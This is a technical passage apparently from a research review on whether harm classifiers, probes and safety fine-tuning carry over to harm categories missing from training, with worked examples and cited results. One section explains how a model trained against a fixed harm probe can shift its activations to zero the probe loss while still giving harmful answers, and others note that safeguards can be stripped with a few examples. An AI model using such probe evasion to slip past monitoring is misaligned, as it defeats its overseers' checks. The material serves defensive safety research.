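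Suppose a cyber classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless text, 2 for chemical harm and 3 for cyber harm. At a threshold of 1.5, it flags 93% of cyber harm, 69% of chemical harm and 7% of harmless text. A team that wants to catch every kind of harm would count the 69% as recall, but a team that wants to catch only cyber harm would count it as a false-positive rate. The AUROC is 0.92 for chemical harm against harmless text and 0.76 for cyber harm against chemical harm.

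Overflow is likely because the training conversations labelled harmless cover defensive, educational and authorised security work and don't include other kinds of harm. The rules "flag cyber harm" and "flag any harm" therefore fit the labels equally well, and the model can learn either one.

Overflow may be better evidence for a shared harm signal than success with a new written policy. If the question is only about cyber attacks, reading it can't explain why the model flags chemical harm. This evidence holds only if the classifier doesn't also flag harmless chemistry questions, as it would if it had just become more likely to answer yes. The argument also depends on the exact wording of the question. Martin and Roger summarise it as "Is this a cyber attack?", but their full criteria for cyber harm begin by telling the classifier to block requests that seek to harm systems or people. Read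 literally, that sentence means a request for a chemical weapon should be flagged.

A second failure, sticking, occurs when a trained classifier keeps answering its old question after being given a new one about familiar data. After training a model to classify harm, Martin and Roger showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Sticking didn't affect the ControlArena results, because those transcripts look different enough from the cyber conversations. But the team's fraud and cyberattack conversations may look much alike, so a classifier trained on fraud could keep flagging fraud after the team changes the definition.

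Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. This suggests that the model could still distinguish cyber from chemical harm, and that classification training had taught it to ignore the distinction. The order of training matters. In one experiment, Martin and Roger used 3,000 classification examples, with one training token each, and 200,000 instruction examples totaling about 800 million tokens. Mixing them diluted the classification training, but finishing the classification training first preserved most of its benefit.

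### Training guards to tell harms apart

Another way to prevent overflow is to include other kinds of harm among the negative examples. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter guard to answer a yes-or-no question about each text. For 4.4 million of the training examples, a language model rewrote harmless text to contain one kind of harm but not a closely related one. The correct answer is yes for questions about the first kind and no for questions about the second.

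They tested the guard on a separately designed list of 52 categories, again using harmful text from a related category as the negative examples. The negative example for physical violence, for instance, describes a kidnapping. A classifier that detected only harm in general would therefore do badly. The table gives results on their validation data, with false-positive rates estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

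| Training | Recall | False positives on related harms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 46.0% | about 8% | 61.1 |
| Public datasets and rewritten text | 95.0% | about 50% | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 85.7% | about 13% | 88.7 |

F1 alone is misleading here because about 63% of the validation examples are positive. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 77, well above the guard trained on public datasets. Adding the rewritten text raised F1 to 84.4, but the guard then flagged about half of the related harms by mistake. Averaging its weights with those of the public-data guard and a small share of the original chat model's weights removed most of these errors. On the final test set, the merged guard had an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons before answering.

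The test categories have new names and boundaries, but the training categories already cover many of the same harms. The training list has categories for guns and for indiscriminate weapons, while the test list has conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Hacking and suicide also appear in both lists in some form. The results therefore show that the guard can follow new definitions, but not that it can detect a harm missing from its training data.

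*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on the same content under different active rules, then tested it on rules from outside the training policy. Training made the guard better at enforcing new rules, but no better at allowing content that the policy no longer prohibited. When a newly added rule prohibited otherwise acceptable content, the guard was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training. When no active rule covered the harmful content, the guard was right 72.2% of the time, slightly below the general model's 73.8%.

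Image guards also struggle when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that guards trained under a very strict or very permissive policy performed much worse when tested under other policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests guards on 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts per image, so a model that gives an image the same verdict under every policy will fail whenever the correct answer changes. Existing models were unreliable on this test.

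The format of the input can matter as much as the policy. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as conversations and records of agents' actions. On two benchmarks with unfamiliar policies, its F1 was 60.52 and 18.26 points higher than the original guard's. The original must have scored below 40 out of 100 on the first benchmark, so much of the improvement may come from handling an unfamiliar format rather than understanding a new kind of harm.

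### Training on the model's own labels

If the team has unlabelled cyberattack conversations, it could also have the classifier label them. Martin and Roger tried this with a model that can either answer immediately or reason first. The model labelled a dataset after reasoning, and they trained it to give those labels immediately as a single token. The improved model then labelled the data again, and after five rounds it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the correct labels.

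The method trains the model's immediate answers on labels the model produces after reasoning, since it classifies better when it reasons first. This training also improves its answers after reasoning, which gives better labels for the next round. In a separate experiment, training Qwen3-8B on single-token cyber labels raised its AUROC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94.

This reduces the need for labels but not for data from the new category. The team would still need realistic cyberattack conversations, similar harmless ones and a clear definition. It would also need a small set of correct labels for testing, because repeated training could reinforce the model's mistakes. For example, the model might consistently label requests to scan a stranger's network as harmless.

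## How safety fine-tuning carries over to unseen categories

The team could also fine-tune the deployed model to refuse harmful requests. Without cyberattack examples, the team would have to train it on refusals of hate speech and fraud and hope that it also refuses requests for malware. This may work even if the team's probe fails on cyberattacks, because a model can refuse more often without getting better at recognising harm.

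### Refusing more without recognising more

Suppose a model computes a harm score for each request and refuses when the score is above 2. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless security questions and 1.5 for cyberattack requests. The model then refuses 31% of the cyberattack requests and 2% of the harmless questions. If training on fraud and hate speech lowers the threshold to 0.5 without changing the scores, the model refuses 84% of the cyberattack requests, but also 31% of the harmless questions.

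A team that tested only harmful requests would see a gain of 53 points and might take it as evidence of a shared harm direction. It therefore has to measure over-refusal as well, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The two rates can be combined into one measure:

separation = Φ⁻¹(harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(harmless requests refused).

In the example, the separation is 1.5 both before and after training, so the model has only become more cautious.

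A rise in separation would show that the model had become better at refusing the right requests, but not necessarily better at recognising harm. The model may already have had a signal for cyberattacks that was only weakly connected to refusal, and training may have strengthened the connection. Steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that refusals can change while the model's judgement of harm stays the same. Fine-tuning can also weaken the connection. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless customer data, 84 of 138 fine-tunes raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten points, although probes could still read harmfulness from the activations.

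The wording of refusals may help them carry over to unseen categories. A typical refusal contains a reason and a standard apology that suits malware, fraud and hate speech equally well. *Refuse without Refusal* separated the two parts and found that training on the apologies led models to rely on superficial cues, which made them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept the models about as safe. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that refusals are especially effective safety examples and suggests that they help models recognise harmful intent. That explanation is untested, and a general rise in refusals would produce the same improvement on harmful requests.

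### Circuit breakers trained on one kind of harm

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment across harm categories in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method changes the model's activations on harmful text so much that it can't continue the text sensibly, instead of teaching it to refuse.

Let h be the original model's activation vector for a piece of text and h′ the fine-tuned model's. On harmful examples, training minimises the rerouting loss

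max(0, cos(h, h′)),

which starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the new activations are at a right angle to the old ones. On harmless examples, it minimises the distance |h − h′|, which keeps the activations where they were. Nearly all the weight is on the rerouting loss at first, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. With all the harmful data, this training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance with plain HarmBench requests from 12.4% to 1.2%.

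Zou and colleagues then split the harmful data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. They averaged the results over six kinds of attack, from plain requests to manipulation of the model's activations. Each model resisted requests from its own category well. Its resistance to requests from other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to its training data. Training on a broad category called "Harmful and Illegal Activities" carried over more widely than training on cybercrime did.

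The broad category may have an advantage because it overlaps with the narrower ones. Illegal activities can include hacking and fraud, so the model trained on them may have seen similar examples. The linear model predicts the same asymmetry, since a probe trained on a broad category does better on one of its parts than a probe trained on that part does on the whole category. The result suggests that the team would do better to fine-tune on a wide mixture of crimes than on fraud and hate speech.

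Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and described the method as relatively robust to a change of category. This is a little surprising because Mistral had no refusal training. Pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues suggested that safety training helps separate harmful text from a model's other abilities. If it also gives the categories of harm more in common within the model, transfer should have been wider in Llama than in Mistral.

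Circuit breakers caused some over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. These figures are for the models trained on all the data, so they don't show whether a model trained only on cybercrime was more selective.

Zou and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that directly compare a fine-tune with a detector. They trained linear probes on the same data, used them to stop harmful answers, and set the thresholds so that the probes flagged about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Mistral complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests without either safeguard, 16.6% with the probe and 4.9% with circuit breakers. For Llama, the figures were 12.4%, 6.6% and 1.2%. Fine-tuning stopped more harmful answers with about the same number of false alarms. But all the categories were in the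 training data, so the comparison doesn't test unseen ones. The Llama probe also read the final layer, which is often not the best one, so a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

### Rare categories in preference training

Many developers train models on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a request x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, it minimises

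−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the safe answer by 10 and lowers that of the unsafe answer by 10, the bracket is 20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13, and the pair has little further effect on training.

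Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared this method with one that presents easier pairs first. They measured difficulty by letting the untrained model answer each request and comparing its answer with the two in the pair:

margin = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer).

The cosines are between sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A high margin means the model already answers much like the safe example, so the pair is easy.

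Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by margin into three stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, so that half of its pairs are available a quarter of the way through. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference, which resets the bracket to 0 and gives the next pairs their full effect.

Kumar and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B on about 7,400 pairs each, starting from versions whose refusals had been removed. They tested the models on three collections of harmful requests, AdvBench, HEx-PHI and SorryBench. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of requests, depending on the model and test set. A language model assigned each training and test request to a category. The table shows the share of requests in some of these categories that received a harmful answer,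 pooled over the three models.

| Category | Share of training data | Share of test data | Harmful answers, standard DPO | Harmful answers, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
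| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

These categories were rare in the training data but still present. Malware made up 2.1% of the data, or about 155 pairs, and economic harm about 250 pairs. That may be enough to change a model's behavior, since Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with only ten examples. Some cyberattack requests may also have been in the much larger category of illegal activity. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with no cyberattack pairs at all.

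Frequency in training also explains only part of the differences. Illegal activity was 12 times as common in training as malware, yet under standard DPO the models gave harmful answers to 21.6% of requests about illegal activity, almost the same rate as for malware. They gave no harmful answers to requests about child sexual abuse, the rarest category. The models did badly on requests for professional advice, perhaps because it is often unclear whether an answer about medicine or law is harmful.

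Kumar and colleagues emphasise that Staged-Competence helped the rare categories most, lowering their rate of harmful answers by 22.2 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the common ones. But the proportional reductions are nearly the same, at 75% and 73%. The common group also includes requests that the labelling model classed as "other" or not clearly harmful, which had the highest rates of harmful answers. When these are excluded, Staged-Competence lowers the rate for the common categories from about 13.8% to 2.3%, a reduction of 84%. By this measure, it helped the common categories somewhat more, and the relative gap between rare and common categories grew.

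Broad over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, refusal rates were at most 1.6% under standard DPO and 1.1% under Staged-Competence. But XSTest mostly checks whether alarming words trigger a refusal, so a model could pass it and still refuse a penetration tester's legitimate request. Ruling that out for malware would require harmless security requests written in the same style as the test requests.

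The starting models are another reason for caution. Their developers had trained them to refuse, and they may still have recognized malware after their refusals were removed. DPO may then have reconnected that recognition to refusal, which is easier than teaching a model to refuse a kind of request that no earlier training covered.

### Leaving out a whole domain of harm

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, left a domain of harm entirely out of a safety fine-tune. Their models can answer a question about a picture in words or by grounding, which means marking a place in the picture. A robot might use such a mark to decide what to pick up. Models that refused to answer a harmful question in words often still marked the place.

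The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse requests from two domains. One was direct harm, such as finding a spot in a room where someone could take drugs unnoticed. The other was social bias, such as pointing out which people in a picture use drugs when the only basis for an answer is a stereotype. The full training set had 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests similar to the harmful ones, and 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks. Each of two further runs left out all the data from one domain, including its harmless examples. The table shows how often each version refused to mark a place.

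| Safety training | Bias, harmful | Bias, harmless | Direct harm, harmful | Direct harm, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Direct harm only | 73.4% | 3.3% | 93.5% | 1.7% |
| Bias only | 90.7% | 0.3% | 78.5% | 4.0% |
| Both domains | 92.8% | 1.3% | 96.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, without harmless look-alikes | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 68.0% |

Refusals of harmful requests are not enough to judge a model. The model in the last row has the best scores on harmful requests in both domains, but it also refuses every harmless request in the bias test.

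The models trained on a single domain were far more selective. Training on bias alone raised refusals of direct harm by 68.8 points, 79% of the gain from training on both domains, and the model refused only 4.0% of the harmless requests. The separation between harmful and harmless requests rose from about 1.0 to 2.5, which is about 59% of the gain from training on both domains, where it reached 3.6. The 59% estimate is rough because the original model refused only three of the 300 harmless requests.

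The harms weren't new to the model, so this result is weaker evidence of transfer between very different harms than it appears. When Shayegani and colleagues asked for an answer in words, the original Qwen model already refused 88.8% of the bias requests and 78.0% of the direct-harm requests. It had learned to refuse both in text but not when marking pictures. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught it to extend its existing refusals to picture marking. A related model, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the bias requests, its reasoning favoured refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it marked someone in the picture more than 99% of the time.

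Another run supports this explanation. Shayegani and colleagues kept 20 refusals in words but removed all the safety examples for marking pictures. Refusals in words rose from 78.0% to 86.5% for direct harm, while refusals to mark a place fell to 1.8% for direct harm and 0.0% for bias. Refusals thus carried over to a new domain with the same kind of output, but not to a new kind of output within the same domain. The ordinary grounding tasks may have contributed to this failure because they always call for a mark. The team concludes that a model trained to refuse in chat should also be tested on any tools it can use, such as a command line.

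A third domain, requests that would lead a robot to injure people or damage property, wasn't in any of the training sets. The original model refused 4.9% of these requests. Training on bias alone raised this to 25.6%, and training on direct harm alone raised it to 82.9%. Training on both raised it to only 68.9%, so adding bias to the direct harm training made transfer worse. The robot requests are closer to direct harm than to bias, so these results fit the idea that transfer depends on how related the harms are. They fit less well with the idea of a single harm direction, because bias training should then have helped much more.

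Within that third domain, the model trained on both domains refused 97.2% of requests that would harm people, but only 59.0% of those that would harm the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property. There were no matching harmless robot requests, so over-refusal could explain some of the gain. On a separate set of harmless requests that look alarming, refusals rose from 15.3% to about 26% after training on either domain.

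To fully hold out cyberattacks, researchers would need to remove cyberattack requests from every stage of a model's safety training, or start with a model that has had no safety training, and then train it to refuse other harms. They could also train a comparison model to refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information. If that model refused cyberattack requests as often as the first, the transfer would come from a general tendency to refuse.

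### Harm probes as a training signal

Developers can train a model with a harm probe instead of examples of refusals. Wehner and Fritz (2025) explored this approach in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* and noted the main concern, that a probe may stop being reliable once a model is trained against it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 conference paper, compared fixed probes with probes retrained as the model changes.

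*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes such an experiment in detail. It used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had refusal training. The probe learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in BeaverTails. At each step, the model answers a batch of harmful and harmless requests, and the probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is positive if the token seems harmful. Training then minimises the average of

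max(0, 1 + z),

plus a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary instructions. The first term is 0 once a token scores −1 or lower.

A fixed probe is easy to evade. Suppose harmful tokens score +2 and harmless ones −2. If fine-tuning shifts all activations so that every score falls by 4, harmful tokens now score −2 and the loss is 0. They still score 4 points above the harmless ones, and the model can keep writing the same harmful answers. The experiment found this kind of shift. With fixed probes, the loss fell to 0, but the answers' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

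Probes that were updated after each step substantially reduced harmful answers, and so did probes retrained from scratch. The updated probes' direction turned by up to 90 degrees during training, so a team's old probe may no longer work after fine-tuning. A newly trained probe still separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' answers to harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said a "bomb" was an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were gibberish. Counting refusals would therefore miss most of the improvement, and a harm score alone would not distinguish a sensible redirection from gibberish. The paper includes only models that retained at least 95% of their performance on general knowledge,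 maths and following instructions, but these tests contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The new behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the refusal direction. Removing that direction raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama model's answers from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the results of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. Their training seems to have changed something other than a general readiness to refuse, so the method is a promising way to test whether different harms share a signal.

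Wording remains a possible explanation. When the researchers trained a new probe and applied it to another harmless "bomb" recipe, the word "bomb" got the highest scores. They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But since the recipe is harmless, the probe may just be reacting to an alarming word. A model trained against such a probe could learn to avoid the word's usual meaning without learning much about harm.

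The experiment also didn't hold out a category. The probe's labels were a random sample from all the BeaverTails categories, and the fine-tuning requests were a general mixture of harms. In the linear model, a fraud probe points along a·u + b·v_fraud, where u is the shared direction. Pushing activations a distance of 1 against the probe moves them 0.89 against u if a = 2 and b = 1, but only 0.45 if a = 1 and b = 2. The team could test whether the training carries over to an unseen category by leaving cyberattacks out of both the probe's labels and the fine-tuning requests, then checking whether the model's answers to cyberattack requests become less harmful while its answers to ordinary security questions stay useful.

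## What errors in weak labels do to transfer

Suppose the team collects 100,000 prompts from testers who tried to provoke harmful answers, and has a small model label them. The small model learned from examples of hate speech and fraud, so it labels every cyberattack request safe. If the team trains its detector on these labels, the training data will include thousands of cyberattack requests labeled safe.

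This can do more damage than having no cyberattack requests in the data. It is also very different from the random mistakes a hurried annotator makes in every category. The linear model shows how each of these three situations affects a probe.

### Random errors

Take a training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and suppose the labeller gets each label wrong with probability e. A share e of the texts labelled harmful are then really harmless, and a share e of those labelled harmless are really harmful. If d is the true mean-difference direction, the probe learns

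(1 − e)·d − e·d = (1 − 2e)·d.

This vector is shorter than d but points the same way. The length of a probe's direction doesn't affect AUROC, so with unlimited data the errors wouldn't lower it as long as e is below 0.5.

When data is limited, wrong labels shrink the signal but leave the chance errors in the averages about the same size. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get an equally good probe. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are. In an earlier example, a probe trained on 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts had an AUROC of 0.83 on an unseen category. If 20% of its labels were wrong, its AUROC would be 0.76, and the team would need about 140 texts of each kind to get back to 0.83.

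Asymmetrical errors can also shorten d without changing its direction. This happens, for example, when an annotator misses 30% of the harmful texts in every category but never flags a harmless one. The direction changes only when errors are more common in some categories than in others.

### A category the labeller always calls safe

Now suppose the labeller is right about hate speech and fraud but calls every cyberattack request safe. Let p be the share of cyberattack requests among the texts labelled safe. They shift the average "safe" text by p(a·u + b·v_cyber), so the probe learns

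d = (1 − p)a·u + (b/2)(v_fraud + v_hate) − p·b·v_cyber.

Because of the last term, the probe treats the direction specific to cyberattacks as a sign of safety. The gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless cyber texts is

(1 − p)a² − p·b².

This is negative once p is greater than a²/(a² + b²), which is 20% if a = 1 and b = 2. Beyond that point, the probe gives attacks lower scores than harmless security questions. The table shows the probe's AUROC on cyberattacks.

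| Cyberattacks among "safe" texts | One direction (a = 2, b = 0) | Large shared part (a = 2, b = 1) | Small shared part (a = 1, b = 2) | Separate directions (a = 0, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

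Unless the model has a single harm direction, training on attacks mislabelled as harmless is worse than training on no attacks. If a team suspects that its labeller misses cyberattacks, it may therefore do better to drop unflagged prompts about computer security than to use them as harmless examples, though this would cause more false alarms on legitimate security work.

The team could easily overlook the problem, because with a = 1 and b = 2, raising p from 0 to 20% lowers AUROC on fraud and hate speech only from 0.89 to 0.88. If the test labels also came from the small model, the team would count the low scores on cyberattacks as correct.

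A labeller that catches some of the attacks does less damage. If cyberattacks make up a share q of the texts labelled harmful, the gap becomes (1 − p)a² + (q − p)b². The category-specific part helps the probe whenever q is larger than p. If the two sets of texts are equally large, this requires the labeller to catch more than half of the attacks.

The size of p depends on where the texts come from. In ordinary traffic, attacks may be so rare that missing all of them hardly matters. Among prompts that testers wrote to cause harm, p can easily reach 10% or 20%.

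### Errors in public safety datasets

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that Islam and Surdeanu used to test held-out topics. The annotators agreed with the original label for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% had been labelled safe but seemed harmful to the annotators, and 12.3% had been labelled harmful but seemed safe. The annotators therefore judged at least 17% of the prompts labelled safe to be harmful.

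The errors were more common in adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose. Annotators changed labels from safe to harmful for 18.7% of these prompts, but for only 7.0% of the others. A detector trained on the original labels could learn to treat a disguise as a sign of safety. This comparison groups prompts by how they are framed, so it doesn't show whether the labels also miss some kinds of harm more than others.

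Preference data has a different problem, which is that the preferred answer can itself be unsafe. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check two preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers even when both were harmful. In one pair, the user wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The preferred answer suggests putting the plate in the boot, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. A model fine-tuned to imitate the preferred answers in this dataset would therefore learn mostly from unsafe ones. In the other dataset, HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe.

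Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. This filter can also keep labelling errors out of the training data. If GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer about cyberattacks safe, no pair on that subject would pass. The training data would then lack the category, but judging by the linear model, that is a smaller problem than training on wrong labels.

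There is a little evidence on label quality by category. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) scored the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF with an automatic judge, MD-Judge. In a category where safety training worked poorly, the preferred answer was the safer one about as often as in other categories, so bad labels don't seem to explain the poor result. But MD-Judge assigned categories only to answers it flagged as unsafe, so this comparison would leave out any kind of harm that it always missed.

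### Which errors a stronger model can correct

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can copy the weak model's errors only if it can predict them. It can't predict random errors, so they tend to cancel out. But if the weak model often labels requests about breaking into networks as safe, the strong model can learn that as a simple rule and may follow it more consistently than the weak model did.

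Wu and Sahai showed that a linear student can sometimes overcome its teacher's errors even when it is able to reproduce them exactly. They excluded independent random errors as too easy. Even when the teacher's labels were barely better than coin flips, the student became almost perfectly accurate with enough of them. But those labels still contained a little information about the right answers. If a teacher calls every cyber text safe, its labels contain no information about which ones are harmful, so adding more of them can't help.

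When a weak teacher's labels are wrong, the student has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. In the analysis of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), noise keeps a student without pretraining from finding the right solution, while a pretrained student starts close enough to it to overcome the teacher's systematic bias. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that already has a difficult but widely useful feature from pretraining and learns an easier, task-specific one from its teacher. If the student trains on the teacher's labels for too long, it can forget the difficult feature.

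If this holds for harm, a model might keep its existing knowledge of cyberattacks after a short fine-tune on weak labels but lose it after a long one. Neither paper tests this on harm categories.

### Weak supervision of harmlessness

The GPT-2 pilot by Ye and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. In its safety experiment, the student recovered about 18% of the gap. The experiment used 6,421 unsafe prompts from two public collections and 5,047 safe prompts, which ChatGPT helped to write, so the models could have told safe prompts from unsafe ones by their style. In one published example, both the teacher and the student failed to recognise an unsafe prompt.

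Ye and colleagues also trained models to continue text without becoming toxic. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the teacher, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the model trained on the original data, so the student closed 63% of the gap. The paper gives 0.373 as the performance gap recovered, but that is the share that remained.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models to pick the preferred answer in CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They randomly divided 12,000 examples into three equal parts, one to train models on correct labels, one for the weak teacher to label and one for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

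Better teachers produced better students, but longer training on weak labels made the students worse. The smallest GPT-2 model was 90.95% accurate after training on correct labels. GPT-2-XL, the largest, eventually became less accurate than that when trained on the smallest model's labels. Yao and colleagues also prove that the difference between the student's error and the teacher's is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that copies its teacher closely therefore can't be much more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher misses all cyberattacks, the student would have to disagree with it about nearly every cyberattack to correct it.

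Overall accuracy would barely reveal such a failure. The smallest Pythia model was 92.45% accurate, so it could have mislabelled every example in a category that made up 5% of the test set. The data was split into three parts at random, so the teacher had trained on the same mix of harms it later labelled.

Modern safety classifiers can serve as the weak labeller too. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful answers from BeaverTails. Then they repeatedly generated attacks, used Llama Guard 3 to score the models' answers for safety and another model to score them for helpfulness, and trained the models on pairs of those answers. On six sets of mostly harmful or controversial prompts, safety scores improved by 41.2%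 on average and helpfulness fell by 9.4%. The models were 17.1% safer than copies trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, although they were trained on at most a sixth as much data.

Saha, Halder and colleagues take all their safety labels from Llama Guard 3, so a category of harm that it always missed could be a serious problem. Their method builds new attacks from earlier ones that produced an answer Llama Guard called unsafe, so its search would move away from the missed category. Any remaining pairs of answers in that category would differ only in helpfulness, with the more helpful answer preferred. Training could therefore make the model better at helping with those attacks. The paper reports results by dataset and doesn't test a category that the labeller misses.

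Average scores can also hide confident mistakes. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, using four combinations of training methods for teacher and student. They counted errors in which the student was confidently wrong (confidence below 0.25 in the correct preference) while the teacher was unsure (0.25 to 0.75). These errors made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the student's errors, depending on the dataset and training methods. They were more common when the student's confidence varied widely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning, though eight settings are too few to establish a reliable threshold.

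This measure would not detect the team's problem. It counts only cases where the teacher has low confidence, and a teacher that always labels cyberattacks as safe may do so with high confidence.

### Teachers labelling unfamiliar data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the team's situation. A small Qwen model learned from comparisons of how helpful answers are, then labelled comparisons of how harmless they are. A larger Qwen model trained on these labels. GPT-4o judged the results, and each model's score is the share of comparisons it won.

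| Weak teacher's training data | Weak | Student, standard method | Student, RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59.82% | 61.38% | 64.04% | 66.98% |
| Harmlessness | 59.82% | 61.49% | 63.60% | 66.98% |

With the standard method, the student recovered 22% of the gap when the teacher was trained without harmlessness labels and 23% when it was trained with them. Those labels may have made more difference than the similar results suggest, because the first student trained on three times as many examples, which could have made up for worse labels from its teacher. That teacher also had no harmlessness labels of any kind, so the result doesn't show what happens when a teacher is trained on some kinds of harm but not others.

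Unfamiliar data did more damage on images. Jeon and colleagues had a weak classifier label photographs distorted in 19 ways it hadn't trained on, such as blur or noise. For 11 of the 19 distortions, a stronger model trained on those labels ended up less accurate than the weak classifier.

RAVEN, an improved method, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. It trains first on the examples where all the teachers agree. This works well if the teachers make different mistakes. But most of the teachers in these experiments differed only in their random starting point, and teachers trained on the same hate speech and fraud labels would probably all miss cyberattacks. RAVEN would then treat the mislabelled attacks as easy examples and train on them first.

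Another approach is to ignore the weak label when the strong model would probably answer correctly without it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a strong model will answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was at least 0.8, they trained the strong model on its own answer. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the student's accuracy on science questions rose from 77.9% with ordinary weak-to-strong training to 83.3%. The teacher scored 64.7%, and a model trained on correct labels scored 93.4%.

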